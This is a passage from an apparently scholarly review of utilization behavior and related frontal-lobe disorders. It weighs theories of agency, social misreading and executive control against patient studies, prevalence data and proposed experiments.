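Pacherie concludes that both theories leave out a layer between motor control and storytelling. People normally form their own intentions and act on them, and she suggests that this has its own feeling of urge or effort. Patients with an anarchic hand still form intentions but cannot impose them on that hand, so they experience their will as powerless. Patients with utilization behavior have lost the ability to form such intentions, so they can no longer experience an action as unwilled.

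This explains the contrast better than either theory alone, and it also fits cases that a mismatch does not explain. Feinberg and colleagues described a man whose anarchic right hand seemed to make movements before he intended them. The hand did what he then came to want, so the strangeness cannot have come from a conflict with his goal. Healthy people who absent-mindedly do the wrong thing do have a conflict, but they don't disown the hand. Pacherie thinks this is mainly because they can stop the action.

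She also disputes Frith and colleagues' claim that the damage in anarchic hand affects only processes outside awareness. Fried and colleagues found that electrical stimulation of the supplementary motor area could make patients feel an urge to move without moving. In an experiment by Haggard and Magno, a magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex delayed volunteers' movements much more than their awareness of moving, while a pulse over the supplementary motor area had more effect on awareness. The supplementary motor area, which Frith and colleagues associated with selecting movements, therefore seems to contribute to the experience of making them.

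There is less evidence that patients with utilization behavior have lost the ability to form intentions. Pacherie relies on Lhermitte's descriptions of patients who became inert and apathetic when nothing around them prompted an action, as one would expect of people with no goals of their own. L.E.'s tendency to use objects between tasks also fits, because the examiner was not supplying a goal at those moments. But an apathetic person may have goals and not care enough to pursue them.

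### Explanations made up after the act

People readily claim actions and choices that were not theirs. In experiments on choice blindness, volunteers choose between two options, and the experimenter secretly gives them the one they rejected. Many accept it and explain why they chose it. D'Ostilio and Garraux mention that people with Huntington's disease sometimes take their involuntary movements to be voluntary. They also describe a patient whose head turned when Delgado stimulated fibers deep in the brain. The patient experienced the movement as spontaneous.

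A patient who says "I thought I had to do it" may therefore have had no such thought before reaching for the comb. Frith and colleagues can accept this, since their account requires that no intention came first. But it also weakens their evidence that the goal was missing, because a patient who intended to sit still, failed, and then looked for a sensible reason would say the same thing, as would one who had briefly lost sight of the goal.

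The complaints of patients with an anarchic hand are more trustworthy because some patients also use the healthy hand to hold the other one back, which shows during the act that they want something different. The contrast is therefore good evidence that goals survive in anarchic hand, but much weaker evidence that they are absent in utilization behavior.

A further difficulty is that, with no desired state, the brain finds neither a mismatch nor a match. If *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* is right, a patient without a goal might feel no ownership of the action at all, and perhaps be puzzled by it. To explain why patients calmly accept what they did, the account needs to assume that people treat an action as theirs unless something contradicts it. *From action intentions to action effects* similarly suggests that people ordinarily have a vivid feeling of authorship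 only rarely, and mostly notice it when an action goes wrong.

Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, offer a way to make this assumption precise. They propose that the brain infers authorship from several cues, giving more weight to the reliable ones, and combines them with its prior expectation by Bayes' rule. With an external cue *e*, such as seeing and feeling the hand move, and an internal cue *i*, such as a conflict with one's goal, the rule in terms of odds is

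$$\frac{P(\text{mine}\mid e,i)}{P(\text{not mine}\mid e,i)}=\frac{P(e\mid \text{mine})}{P(e\mid \text{not mine})}\times\frac{P(i\mid \text{mine})}{P(i\mid \text{not mine})}\times\frac{P(\text{mine})}{P(\text{not mine})}$$

Some invented numbers show how two patients with the same external evidence can reach opposite conclusions about whether an action is their own. Suppose the prior odds are even, the sight and feel of the hand taking the comb are nine times as likely if the action is the patient's own, and a conflict with the patient's goal is fifty times as likely if it is not. A patient who detects the conflict ends with odds of 9 to 50, or about a 15 percent probability that the action is theirs. A patient who cannot detect the conflict leaves it out of the calculation and ends with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

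Moore and Fletcher acknowledge that much of this is speculative, and that multiplying the cues assumes they are independent, which they may not be in patients. Their proposal also doesn't require Frith and colleagues' stronger claim. Moore and Fletcher write that patients cannot access their goals, so a goal might exist somewhere in the brain without contributing to the judgment. That would explain equally well why patients accept their actions, but not why the goal failed to stop the action.

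Measuring intentional binding would help because it doesn't rely on patients' explanations. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020) report in *Alien limb syndrome* that abnormal binding in people with corticobasal syndrome was related to changes in a network centered on the region just in front of the supplementary motor area. Researchers could place a button that sounds a tone within reach of a patient with utilization behavior, and compare binding for unprompted presses with binding for presses made on request. Weaker binding for the unprompted presses would suggest that the patient claimed them only afterwards. Equal binding would be harder to interpret, because an object might trigger a movement that the predictor forecasts in the usual way.

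### Hanging a picture without a goal

The account's most serious problem is explaining what patients do once they have started acting. Pacherie reports that in the museum scene at Lhermitte's home, one patient selected pictures standing on the floor, noticed a hammer and nails, drove a nail into the wall and hung a painting. Blakemore and colleagues call the actions in utilization behavior stereotyped responses to objects, which seems a poor description of what he did. The nail has to go in before the picture goes up, and each step has its own result to aim for. Even pouring a glass of water requires stopping when the glass is full.

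The definition of a controller raises the same problem. If a controller finds the command that will produce a desired state, it should have nothing to do when there is no desired state. Frith and colleagues' account therefore requires the object itself to provide the controller's input.

One reply is that only the highest goal is missing. The sight of the carafe starts a learned routine, which supplies a desired state for each step, such as a full glass. The patient lacks a reason for pouring water in this room at this moment. This fits Pacherie's point that motor control appears intact, but it changes the theory considerably, because the patient now has many desired states and each step matches its own. The same is true of an anarchic hand that picks up a pencil and scribbles, so the difference between the patients must depend entirely on the highest goal. The reply also relies on routines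 taken from Norman and Shallice's theory.

Another reply is that subgoals aren't needed because the result of each action prompts the next. A nail in the wall prompts someone to hang something on it, much as a filled glass prompts drinking. This could produce a sensible order when everything is in view. It less easily explains what happened when the man noticed the hammer after selecting his pictures. If he picked it up because he wanted to hang one of them, he had already kept that aim from one step to the next.

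Wolpe and colleagues propose a different theory for alien limb, without separate goals and commands. They use the term broadly enough to include anarchic hand. In this theory, the brain predicts what the body will feel, and when a prediction is precise enough to outweigh current evidence from the senses, the muscles produce the movement that fulfills it. They attribute unwanted movements to predictions that carry too much weight because the medial frontal lobe no longer adjusts them. If the theory were applied to utilization behavior, a missing desired state would be a missing or weak prediction at a higher level, such as "I am listening to the doctor." The picture-hanging would still need predictions that last over several steps.

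According to one proposal, the movements of an alien limb also lack a desired state. If so, a missing desired state cannot by itself explain why other patients accept what they do. The difference would have to depend on whether the patient has some other goal that the movement conflicts with.

Besnard and colleagues' objection to Norman and Shallice's theory also applies to this explanation of imitation. A missing goal could explain why patients fail to stop copying, but not where a meaningless gesture comes from. The best available answer is probably that the examiner's raised arms supply a desired state, which the patient adopts for lack of any other. That would again mean that these patients take their goals from outside rather than having none.

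Hiding the hammer could test whether such a goal lasts once its cue has gone. If a patient who has picked up a picture and a nail goes into the next room to look for a hammer, some goal must be guiding the search, because nothing in view prompts it. If the patient puts the nail down and turns to the nearest object, the objects themselves were probably prompting each action.

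## Fourth explanation: a misreading of what the examiner wants

If these patients take their goals from outside, they may take them from the examiner rather than from the objects. People rarely hand things over without a reason, so when an examiner silently puts a comb in a patient's hand, the patient has to work out what the examiner wants. "Comb your hair" is an obvious guess. On the social view, patients with utilization behavior act on this guess. They are trying to do what the examiner seems to be asking, but they have misunderstood what the examiner wants.

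This view easily explains why patients are calm afterwards, since "I thought I had to do it" would be true. It also explains long sequences of actions, since a guest who believes his host wants a picture hung has a reason to go and find a hammer.

### From a flaw in the test to a hypothesis

Lhermitte came close to this view in 1983, when he wrote that presenting an object implied an order to use it. Jarry and colleagues point out that he saw a social dimension in both utilization and imitation, but that few later authors pursued this idea. Most of them treated the implied order as a fault in his method, as Shallice and colleagues did when they devised the incidental test.

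The implied order can't be the whole explanation, because Lhermitte's healthy controls faced the same silent examiner and were puzzled too, yet left the objects alone. The patients must therefore differ in how they resolve the puzzle.

In *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*, Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2011) explained this difference by proposing that some frontal patients misunderstand the examiner's intentions. As Iaccarino and colleagues summarize it, people normally understand a social situation automatically and immediately, which gives them a "shared world" with the others in it. A healthy person understands that odd things happen in medical examinations and that they may not need to do anything with a glass placed in their hand. Besnard and colleagues expected environmental dependency to be strongly related to a disorder of theory of mind, the ability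 to work out what other people intend, believe or feel.

Jarry and colleagues, from the same research group at Angers in France, later put the idea differently. They proposed that the patient often notices that the situation is ambiguous but cannot reject its most immediate interpretation. This changes the prediction, because a patient who reads other people well but cannot refuse what they seem to propose might pass every test of theory of mind, while one who misreads them should do badly.

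### The 2011 study

Besnard and colleagues compared 30 patients with frontal lesions, 20 with lesions in deeper structures, and 10 with lesions toward the back of the brain. Every patient went through all three procedures for eliciting utilization behavior. In the frontal group, nobody used the objects in the incidental test, three patients used them under Lhermitte's procedure, and 12 used them under verbal generation.

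The first two figures fit the social view. Patients left the objects alone when the examiner did nothing to suggest using them, and a few used them when he handed them over. The third figure fits poorly, because in verbal generation the examiner tells the patient not to touch anything. If patients use objects because they think the examiner wants them to, this instruction should have reduced the number who did so, but the number was four times as high as under Lhermitte's procedure.

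A defender could answer that the way the examiner presents the objects contradicts his words. Suddenly revealing the objects that the patient is talking about looks like an invitation, and the patient needs some skill at reading people to recognize it as a test of self-control. This is plausible, but the hypothesis can then explain why patients use the objects whether or not they were told to leave them alone, which makes it hard to refute. The combined effect of words and objects, which the procedure was designed to produce, predicts the high figure without this extra assumption.

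Besnard and colleagues also concluded that environmental dependency was specific to frontal damage. If this means that none of the other 30 patients used the objects, the evidence is strong for verbal generation and weak for Lhermitte's procedure. If the three people affected in Lhermitte's procedure were distributed at random among the 60 patients, all three would be in the frontal group about 12 percent of the time. For the 12 people affected in verbal generation, the chance is roughly one in 16,000.

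Within the frontal group, dependent patients did about as well as the others on executive tests, except in the time they took to complete the Stroop test. Besnard and colleagues treated the general result as a challenge to the idea that poor executive control causes the behavior. The result does count against the supervisory theory, though a comparison within 30 patients can miss a moderate difference. The Stroop exception also weakens the challenge, because that test resembles the situation with the carafe more closely than most executive tests do. However, a single difference among many tests may be chance.

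The lesions pointed to the right orbitofrontal cortex, part of the orbital surface that Lhermitte had suspected. This agreement has some value as evidence, but the location does not show whether the lost ability was social. The 2011 results are stronger evidence against one rival explanation than for the social hypothesis.

### Answers to impossible questions

Better evidence for the social view comes from a task with no objects to grasp and no gestures to copy. The Angers group gave patients unsolvable arithmetic problems. In one, Mrs. Durand buys three steaks and four fillets of beef from the butcher, and the patient has to say how old she is. J.B., a 24-year-old man with damage to both frontal lobes after a road accident, multiplied three by four and rejected 12 as too young. He then put the two digits side by side and decided she was 34.

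Jarry and colleagues call this cognitive adherence, meaning that the patient cannot dispute what the examiner proposes, however absurd. They describe the same thing in a task where patients put the steps of an everyday activity in order. One patient arranged the steps for changing a flat tire correctly but included "ask for the bill", explaining that he would ask the mechanic who had helped him.

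J.B. calculated a result, checked whether it was a believable age, discarded it and tried again. This is hard to describe as an unsupervised routine, though numbers in a school-style problem might trigger calculation much as a carafe triggers pouring. Jarry and colleagues also report work by Aubin in which the patients who answered such problems did better on cognitive tests than the patients who rejected them.

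J.B. was one of four patients whom Jarry and colleagues describe in detail. All four had normal scores on executive tests, and three had normal theory of mind. Their dependency took different forms:

| Patient | Used objects | Imitated | Solved impossible problems | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.H., 50, head injury | Yes | No | 4 of 6 | Normal |
| G.R., 47 when injured | No | Yes | No | Normal |
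| J.B., 24, head injury | No | No | All 6 | Normal |
| A.L., 73, stroke | Yes | No | All 6 | Moderately impaired |

The most persuasive evidence for the social view comes from G.R. He copied the examiner's gestures even after being told to stop, and said that he remembered the instruction but had not known what to do when he saw the gestures. When the examiner repeated the instruction and tested him again a few minutes later, G.R. answered each gesture with a different one, and explained that he had obeyed by making "other gestures." He could evidently stop himself from copying, but he could not sit still, as healthy people do, while someone gestured at him. A belief that he had to respond to the examiner's gestures explains this easily, whereas neither a released habit of copying nor a triggered routine explains it well.

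J.H. put a pencil into a sharpener although he could repeat the instruction not to use the objects. He said afterwards that he had wondered what the examiner wanted, since the objects were in front of him. His remark also fits the misreading explanation, but it is weaker evidence because he made it after the act.

A.L.'s behavior is much harder to explain with the social view. With coffee-making things in front of her, she put coffee and sugar in the cup and emptied the bottle of water into the kettle. When the examiner asked about it, she mentioned the instruction not to use anything herself and asked him to excuse her. Her apology suggests she knew he hadn't wanted her to do it. She may have remembered the instruction only when he questioned her, but then she had failed to keep it in mind while she acted, and the supervisory theory describes that failure better.

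The results from the four patients also make a single social deficit less likely. G.R. correctly objected that the impossible problems could not be solved, but he could not help responding to gestures. J.B. answered every impossible problem but left objects alone. A general inability to refuse the examiner should have affected both men more evenly. A year later, J.B. no longer answered the impossible problems and was astonished by his earlier answers, so he had not just been humoring the examiner.

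### Testing the link with theory of mind

Besnard and colleagues looked for the predicted link in two studies that appeared in 2016. One, *Frontal versus dysexecutive syndromes* (Besnard, Allain and colleagues, 2018 in print), divided eight patients with frontal damage by whether they had poor executive function. Environmental dependency distinguished the group with normal executive function, the opposite of what the supervisory theory predicts. But only four of the eight patients showed it, and only one of those four had a theory of mind deficit. They are probably the same four patients Jarry and colleagues describe, since the pattern of scores matches, so the two publications should not count as separate support.

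The other study, *Discrepancy between social and nonsocial decision-making under uncertainty following prefrontal lobe damage*, compared 15 frontal patients with 30 healthy people. The patients did worse on two tests of theory of mind and showed more environmental dependency, but they made normal choices in a gambling task. Frontal patients with environmental dependency did not differ from those without it in theory of mind, executive function or gambling, so the patients' poorer theory of mind is weak evidence for the social hypothesis.

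The tests may have been the wrong ones. In one, the patient sees a comic strip, such as a prisoner sawing through the bars of his cell, and picks the picture that completes the story. In the other, the patient looks at a photograph of someone's eyes and chooses the word for what that person feels. Neither test requires the patient to interact with anyone in the scene or photograph. Jarry and colleagues cite work by Ozonoff's team in 1991 on people with Asperger's syndrome, who could pass tests like these and still have great difficulty in real encounters. That is a good reason to distrust a normal score, but it also means that the tests chosen to confirm the hypothesis can no longer count against it, and someone needs to devise a better one.

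Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues used a test closer to social life in *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia* (2018). They reviewed the records of 32 patients with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia at a Paris hospital, most of them at an early stage. The patients had read short stories and had to notice when a character committed a faux pas. Flanagan and colleagues combined the patients' answers to follow-up questions about what the character had intended and how the victim felt into a "mental attribution" score.

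The clinicians tested for utilization by placing objects such as a pencil or a mobile phone within reach, one at a time, while the patient was busy with something else. To test for imitation, they clapped, slapped their thighs and gave a military salute. Thirteen patients imitated, five used objects, and only three did both. The scores for the two behaviors were practically unrelated. This weakens the social hypothesis, whose advantage was that one misunderstanding could explain both behaviors.

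Flanagan and colleagues looked for the combination of test scores that best predicted each behavior. Nothing predicted utilization behavior, which is unsurprising with only five cases. For imitation, five scores together accounted for 64 percent of the variation between patients. Three were from the Wisconsin card-sorting test, one was from a test in which the patient learns a sequence of three hand movements and keeps it going alone, and one was for mental attribution. All but the attentional errors in card sorting remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Flanagan and colleagues concluded that executive problems and trouble reading intentions both contribute to imitation.

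The published figures do not support this as clearly as the summary suggests. The imitation score ran from 0 to 3, with 3 as normal, so a positive coefficient should mean that a higher test score goes with less imitation:

| Predictor | Share of importance | Coefficient | Direction if 3 is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-sorting categories completed | 0.410 | +0.539 | Better sorting, less imitation |
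| Perseverative errors in card sorting | 0.230 | +0.105 | More errors, less imitation |
| Hand-movement sequence | 0.169 | −1.702 | Better performance, more imitation |
| Mental attribution | 0.104 | −1.249 | Better attribution, more imitation |
| Attentional errors in card sorting | 0.087 | +0.284 | More errors, less imitation |

On this reading, only the first row fits the conclusion, and the row for mental attribution contradicts the social hypothesis. The analysis may have used a reversed score, with higher numbers for more imitation. The other four rows would then make sense, but the strongest predictor would have the wrong sign. This may be because completed categories and perseverative errors overlap a great deal, and a regression can give one of two overlapping measures a misleading sign. The reported average mental attribution score is also 3.92, although the stated maximum is 2.

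The 64 percent is probably too high as well. The 12 candidate scores can form 4,096 subsets, and there were only 32 patients, 19 of whom had the same normal imitation score. A search for the best subset here will find some good fits by luck, and correcting the chosen model afterwards does not remove that luck. The result needs to be repeated in new patients before it can count as strong evidence. Even in this model, mental attribution contributed about a tenth of the predictive importance, far less than the card-sorting scores.

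Flanagan and colleagues also mention a simpler source of confusion. Earlier in the same examination, the clinicians had asked the patients to copy gestures and repeat words as part of the usual tests of movement and language. A patient who had just earned approval for copying might reasonably keep copying. This explanation supports the broad claim that the examiner's behavior shapes the response, but it does not require a deficit in theory of mind.

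### After an explicit order

Imitation is the best evidence for the social view. The theory of learned routines does not easily explain why patients copy meaningless gestures, but a patient could sensibly think that a doctor who raises his arms and looks expectant wants to be copied. The social view also explains why patients use the objects in Lhermitte's procedure, at least the first time. If misreading the examiner were the whole explanation, telling the patient not to use the objects should end the behavior.

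Of the five patients who used objects in Flanagan and colleagues' study, four stopped when the clinician told them to, as one would expect if they had misunderstood what the clinician wanted. The fifth stopped but began again after a short interval. Of the 13 who imitated gestures, five stopped for good and eight started again. These eight had understood the instruction well enough to obey it at first. They may have thought it applied only to the earlier gestures, but it seems at least as likely that they stopped following it once their attention had moved on.

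Most of Lhermitte's patients went on using objects after he told them to stop, and could repeat what he had said. If they were misreading him, they must have taken a silent gesture more seriously than a plain sentence from the same person. The Angers group's idea that patients cannot reject the immediate interpretation explains this better, because a patient may know what the doctor said and still give in to what the doctor seems to be offering. But on this account patients understand the examiner and fail to act on what they have understood, which looks much like weak supervision apart from the emphasis on other people.

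Misreading the examiner also poorly explains why patients use objects during another task. The patient L.E. handled irrelevant objects while the examiner was asking for something else, so L.E. would have had to think that the examiner wanted both. C.U. went on emptying the experimenter's wallet after agreeing that it was not his. Nobody had made a request that the woman in the nursing home could have misread when she tried to open every window lock.

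The Angers group itself eventually separated two conditions. *Environmental dependency phenomena in schizophrenia* (Besnard, Pivette and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an executive form of dependency, which it links to the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, from a social form, which it links to the orbital part. The study compared 17 people with schizophrenia with 28 healthy people and reported that either form could appear without the other. Such a division would explain why the studies disagree, since A.L. and G.R. could have different disorders. But unless researchers decide beforehand which behavior belongs to which form, they can easily assign any patient who doesn't fit one form to the other after the fact.

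### Separating the examiner from the object

A decisive test would keep the object the same and change what the patient can reasonably think the examiner wants. In one condition, the examiner would silently hand the patient a comb. In another, a colleague looking for keys would empty a pocket onto the desk and leave a comb behind, which would draw the patient's attention to the comb without suggesting a request. In a third, the patient would wait alone in a room with a comb on the table, filmed with consent given some time before.

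The researchers would also need to know what the patient thinks the examiner wants before the patient reaches for the object. They could place a comb behind a clear screen, ask, "What do I want you to do with this?", and lift the screen after the patient answers. On half of the trials they should ask only at the end, because the question may remind the patient of an instruction.

If patients use the comb because they misread the examiner, what they say they are meant to do with it should match what they do. A patient who says "leave it there" and then combs their hair has understood the examiner, so a misreading cannot be the cause. Such a patient might still be unable to resist what the examiner seems to propose. Observing them in the waiting room, with no examiner present, would test this. On either version of the social view, the patient should leave the comb on the table there. On the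 supervisory theory, they should pick it up at least as often as they do with the examiner, since no task is competing with it.

Imitation also needs to be tested separately from the patient's wish to please the examiner. The patient could watch through a window as someone gestures to a third person. If the patient copied a salute meant for somebody else, it would be hard to explain as an attempt to please the examiner.

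## How common the behavior is, and in which patients

Published estimates of how common utilization behavior is after frontal damage vary widely. Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru found it in 45 percent of their patients with focal frontal lesions. De Renzi, Cavalleri and Facchini (1996), in *Imitation and utilisation behaviour*, checked whether it was such a frequent sign of frontal disease. They tested 78 people with focal brain lesions in two sessions, making gestures in front of them and presenting a set of objects. Of the 52 with frontal lesions, 39 percent imitated the gestures, but only two used the objects. Two years earlier, Brazzelli and colleagues had reported one case among 42 frontal patients, presumably P.G., the girl with incidental utilization.

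Studies of dementia have reported both the highest rates of the behavior and no cases at all. Ghosh and Dutt (2010), in *Utilisation behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, found it in 16 of 20 people with frontotemporal dementia and in none of 34 with probable Alzheimer's disease. Ghosh's team obtained almost the same result in a second study, which appeared in print in 2013. But according to Iaccarino and colleagues, Bathgate and colleagues did not see the behavior in either disease when they compared several dementias in 2001.

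The rate of utilization behavior can depend heavily on the test, even within one group of patients. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior: Clinical and theoretical approaches*, compared Lhermitte's procedure, the incidental test and their own verbal generation procedure.

| Study | Patients | Procedure | Patients who used objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazzelli and colleagues, 1994 | 42 frontal | Incidental form reported | 1 (2%) |
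| De Renzi and colleagues, 1996 | 52 frontal | Examiner presents objects | 2 (4%) |
| Bathgate and colleagues, 2001 | Frontotemporal dementia; Alzheimer's disease | General comparison of behavior | None in either group |
| Besnard and colleagues, 2010 | 25 frontal | Lhermitte's procedure | 3 (12%) |
| | The same 25 | Incidental test | 3 (12%) |
| | The same 25 | Verbal generation | 14 (56%) |
| Ghosh and Dutt, 2010 | 20 frontotemporal dementia; 34 Alzheimer's disease | Caregiver interview and observation | 16 (80%); none |
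| Ghosh's team, 2013 | Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia; Alzheimer's disease | Personal history, observation and tests with objects | 78%; none |

Lhermitte found utilization behavior in 13 of 29 patients and De Renzi in 2 of 52, a difference too large to be chance. The procedure probably doesn't explain it, because De Renzi and colleagues seem to have followed Lhermitte's method closely. Imitation was also less common in their study, but the drop was proportionally much smaller, from 96 to 39 percent. This pattern would appear if their patients were less severely affected and utilization behavior is a later stage than imitation, as Lhermitte's group thought. It would also appear if De Renzi and colleagues used a stricter definition of use. Referral may also have contributed, since doctors who knew of Lhermitte's interest probably sent him their most striking cases.

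### Three procedures, mostly different patients

Besnard and colleagues tested 25 patients with frontal lesions, 10 with damage toward the back of the brain and 35 healthy people. Three frontal patients used objects in Lhermitte's procedure and three in the incidental test, but no patient did so in both. This is surprising if incidental utilization is the more severe form, because a patient who picks up objects while busy with something else should find it even harder to leave them alone when an examiner hands them over.

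With such small numbers, the lack of overlap is weak evidence. Two unrelated tests that each picked three of the 25 patients at random would show no overlap about two times in three. The tests may detect different problems, which would fit Shallice and colleagues' distinction between induced and incidental use. Or the behavior may come and go, so that each test misses most of the patients who are prone to it. Repeating the same test on the same patients would help to decide, because results that changed from one day to the next would suggest that the behavior comes and goes.

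Verbal generation identified utilization behavior in 14 of the frontal patients, more than twice as many as the two older procedures together. Nearly all the use occurred when the objects matched the activity the patient was describing. If seeing an object were enough to trigger an action, patients should have handled the unrelated objects about as often. Describing the activity may have partly prepared the patient to perform it. A more ordinary explanation is that the patients were using their hands to illustrate what they were saying, as someone explaining how to post a letter may pick up the envelope. They had been told not to touch anything, so this is still a lapse of control, but a less strange one than pouring and drinking a glass of water.

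Most of the behavior Besnard and colleagues counted was toying, so their 56 percent can't be compared with the 80 percent reported by Ghosh and Dutt, who counted only "frank and coherent" use. Besnard and colleagues would probably have found far fewer cases by that standard.

They discussed the behavior as a deficit of executive control, although patients' total utilization scores did not correlate with their results on executive tests. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence against the supervisory theory. In a group of 25, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and a total that consists mainly of toying may be a poor measure of the behavior the theory is meant to explain.

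The incidental result also proved fragile, since the same test found no cases in the laboratory's 2011 study.

### Lesions confined to the frontal cortex

Chapados Noreau points out that two of the six patients identified in 2010 using the older procedures had frontotemporal dementia, and that the damage in the other four extended beyond the frontal lobe. As in Lhermitte's original cases, it was therefore impossible to tell whether the frontal cortex was responsible. She studied this question in her thesis at McGill University, in work also published as Chapados and Petrides (2014), *Utilization behavior after lesions restricted to the frontal cortex*.

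Chapados and Petrides studied 20 patients with damage only to the frontal cortex and the white matter immediately beneath it. The damage came from tumor removal in 13 patients, epilepsy surgery in four and a stroke in three. They compared these patients with 16 patients who had had temporal lobe surgery and 20 healthy people. One person in each group used objects, and they concluded that utilization behavior is not a specific result of damage limited to the frontal cortex.

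The procedure was a compromise between Lhermitte's and the incidental test. At set times during a longer examination, the examiner placed one of six sets of objects on the desk within reach and took it away after 30 seconds. She watched the person's hands but put nothing in them, and she said nothing, even in answer to questions. She did not run a second round in which she told people to stop.

The threshold for utilization was high, because an action had to combine two objects for their intended purpose, such as writing on the paper with the pen. Everything else counted as toying. Two of the six sets contained only one object each, a pair of sunglasses and a small box, so on a literal reading nothing anyone did with them could count as utilization. Under this rule, Lhermitte's patient who put on three pairs of glasses might have scored only for toying.

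The three people counted as showing the behavior had little in common. The frontal patient poured water from the carafe and drank it, which is a classic example. The temporal patient scribbled on the paper, which is not unusual during a psychological examination. The healthy woman took a tissue from a desk behind the examiner, wiped the laptop screen and threw the tissue away. Her action is weak evidence that healthy people show the sign, because the tissue wasn't one of the test objects and she had a good reason to use it.

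But the frontal patient is an awkward case too, because surgeons had also removed the front part of the body of the corpus callosum. None of the remaining 19 patients used objects, which strengthens the conclusion that cortical damage alone is not enough to cause the behavior.

The study is strong evidence against Lhermitte's 1986 figure for patients like these, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. If 45 percent of such patients used objects, as Lhermitte found, a group of 20 would include at most one who did so in only about 1 of 9,000 samples. If the true rate were 12 percent, as with either of the older procedures in 2010, the same result would occur 29 percent of the time.

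The finding applies to patients like these, who were tested almost eight years after their surgery or stroke on average and had no grasp reflex. In some of Lhermitte's patients, utilization behavior was present soon after the injury and later disappeared. Chapados Noreau suggests that swelling and inflammation may temporarily disturb a much larger area than the lesion, including structures outside the frontal lobe. She also notes that the long-lasting published cases tend to involve large lesions on both sides, or damage to the caudate nucleus and nearby structures. A slowly growing tumor or years of epilepsy might also have given other parts of the brain time to compensate before the operation.

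Nineteen of the 20 frontal patients had damage on one side only. The exception was a woman who had lost a small part of both supplementary motor areas about 12 years earlier, and she did not use the objects. Her case suggests that damage to both areas has to be fairly extensive, or fairly recent, to produce the behavior. It does not refute Boccardi and colleagues' idea of a double anarchic hand, because the surgeons had removed only the upper part of each area and she had had 12 years to recover.

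The study is more convincing about toying. Thirteen of the 20 frontal patients, 8 of the 16 temporal patients and 8 of the 20 healthy people handled an object at least once, and chance could easily produce these differences. Most people who toyed did so only once, usually with the pen and paper, and most of them soon put the pen down when they noticed that nobody wanted anything from them. When the pen and paper are excluded, the rates were 25 percent for frontal patients, about 19 percent for temporal patients and 30 percent for healthy people.

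The examiner knew which group each person belonged to, and nobody scored the sessions independently from video. Even so, four in ten healthy people toyed with the objects, so any count that includes toying is suspect unless the researchers report the same count for healthy people. The result applies less directly to verbal generation, where the examiner has told people not to touch.

### What caregivers see at home

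Ghosh and Dutt did not rely on a short session at a desk. They asked caregivers detailed questions about the behavior in a semi-structured interview, and then watched for it while they interviewed the patient with common objects nearby. This gives a patient many more opportunities to show it. If a patient uses an object inappropriately with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance that an observer sees it at least once in *n* occasions is

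$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose *p* is 5 percent. An examiner who presents six sets of objects will see the behavior in about 26 percent of such patients, while a husband or wife who is present on a hundred occasions will almost certainly see it. These numbers are invented and the occasions are not independent, but the difference in the number of occasions could by itself make the behavior a rare finding in the clinic and a common one at home.

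More opportunity also means more chances to mistake ordinary behavior for a symptom. Making tea in one's own kitchen is not in itself utilization behavior, so the caregiver has to judge whether there was a reason for it. Ghosh and Dutt studied a comparison group of 34 people with Alzheimer's disease in the same way, and none of them showed the behavior. If the questions had merely picked up everyday habits, some of these people should have shown it too. Interviewers who know the diagnosis may still press harder for examples when they expect to find them.

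Everyday objects were the most common triggers, and in at least 75 percent of the patients who used objects, the actions tended to match habits from before the illness. This fits Norman and Shallice's theory well, because practice should make a routine easier to trigger. It also makes it harder for caregivers to judge whether a patient had a reason for an action, since a reason is easiest to imagine when the action is a familiar habit.

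Fourteen of these 16 patients showed incidental utilization. This is a problem for the social explanation, that patients misread the examiner, because there is usually no examiner at home.

The diagnosis itself does not explain the high rate. Lagarde and colleagues found utilization behavior in only two of 18 people with the behavioral variant, and Flanagan and colleagues in five of 32, most of them at an early stage. Severity seems to matter. In a comparison by Iaccarino and colleagues, Ghosh and Dutt's patients averaged 17 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of general cognition, and Bathgate's averaged 21, although Ghosh and Dutt's had been ill for less time (2.5 years against 4.2). Iaccarino and colleagues also call Ghosh and Dutt's patients older, but give their mean age as 59, against 62 for Bathgate's, so either the description or the ages must be wrong.

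A lower score after a shorter illness suggests either a more aggressive disease or families who noticed it late. Ghosh, Dutt and colleagues, in *Using the Revised Diagnostic Criteria for Frontotemporal Dementia in India*, describe the disease in India as "advanced and florid" and mention earlier evidence that Asian patients have different symptoms from Western ones. Their figure of about 80 percent may be accurate for their clinic in Kolkata but too high for a clinic that sees patients earlier in the disease.

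The second study from Ghosh's team used personal histories, observation of spontaneous behavior and tests with objects. Iaccarino and colleagues report that 78 percent of the patients with the behavioral variant showed utilization behavior, 66 percent showed the incidental form and 59 percent imitated. None of the patients with Alzheimer's disease showed any of these behaviors. Julie Snowden, a co-author, had also worked on Bathgate's study, so the difference between zero in that study and 78 percent in this one is not simply a disagreement between separate research groups. The title of the later study is phrased as a question about whether researchers have been underrating these behaviors.

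In these patients utilization was more common than imitation, the reverse of what both Lhermitte and De Renzi found. This should not happen if imitation always came first. Caregivers may be more likely to notice and remember someone using objects than someone copying a gesture, but the result is still a reason not to treat the two signs as fixed stages.

### Depression, childhood hyperactivity and drugs

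Researchers have also reported the behavior in people with no known brain lesion. In 1993 Lhermitte described 60 patients from a psychiatric ward. Eighteen of them, all with major depression, showed imitation, utilization or both. Iaccarino and colleagues quote his conclusion that this was "an unexpected focal specific neurological sign in a psychiatric disease."

The figure of 18 out of 60 can't be used as the rate of utilization behavior in depression, because the 18 include patients who only imitated and the 60 were drawn from the whole ward, when the denominator should be the number who had major depression. In describing the sign as focal, Lhermitte also assumed what the study might have tested. If people without focal damage show it, depression may disturb the frontal lobes, or the sign may be less specific than he thought. Depressed people may also be unusually passive and ready to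 go along with whatever a doctor seems to propose, which would make Lhermitte's silent presentation of objects an especially poor test.

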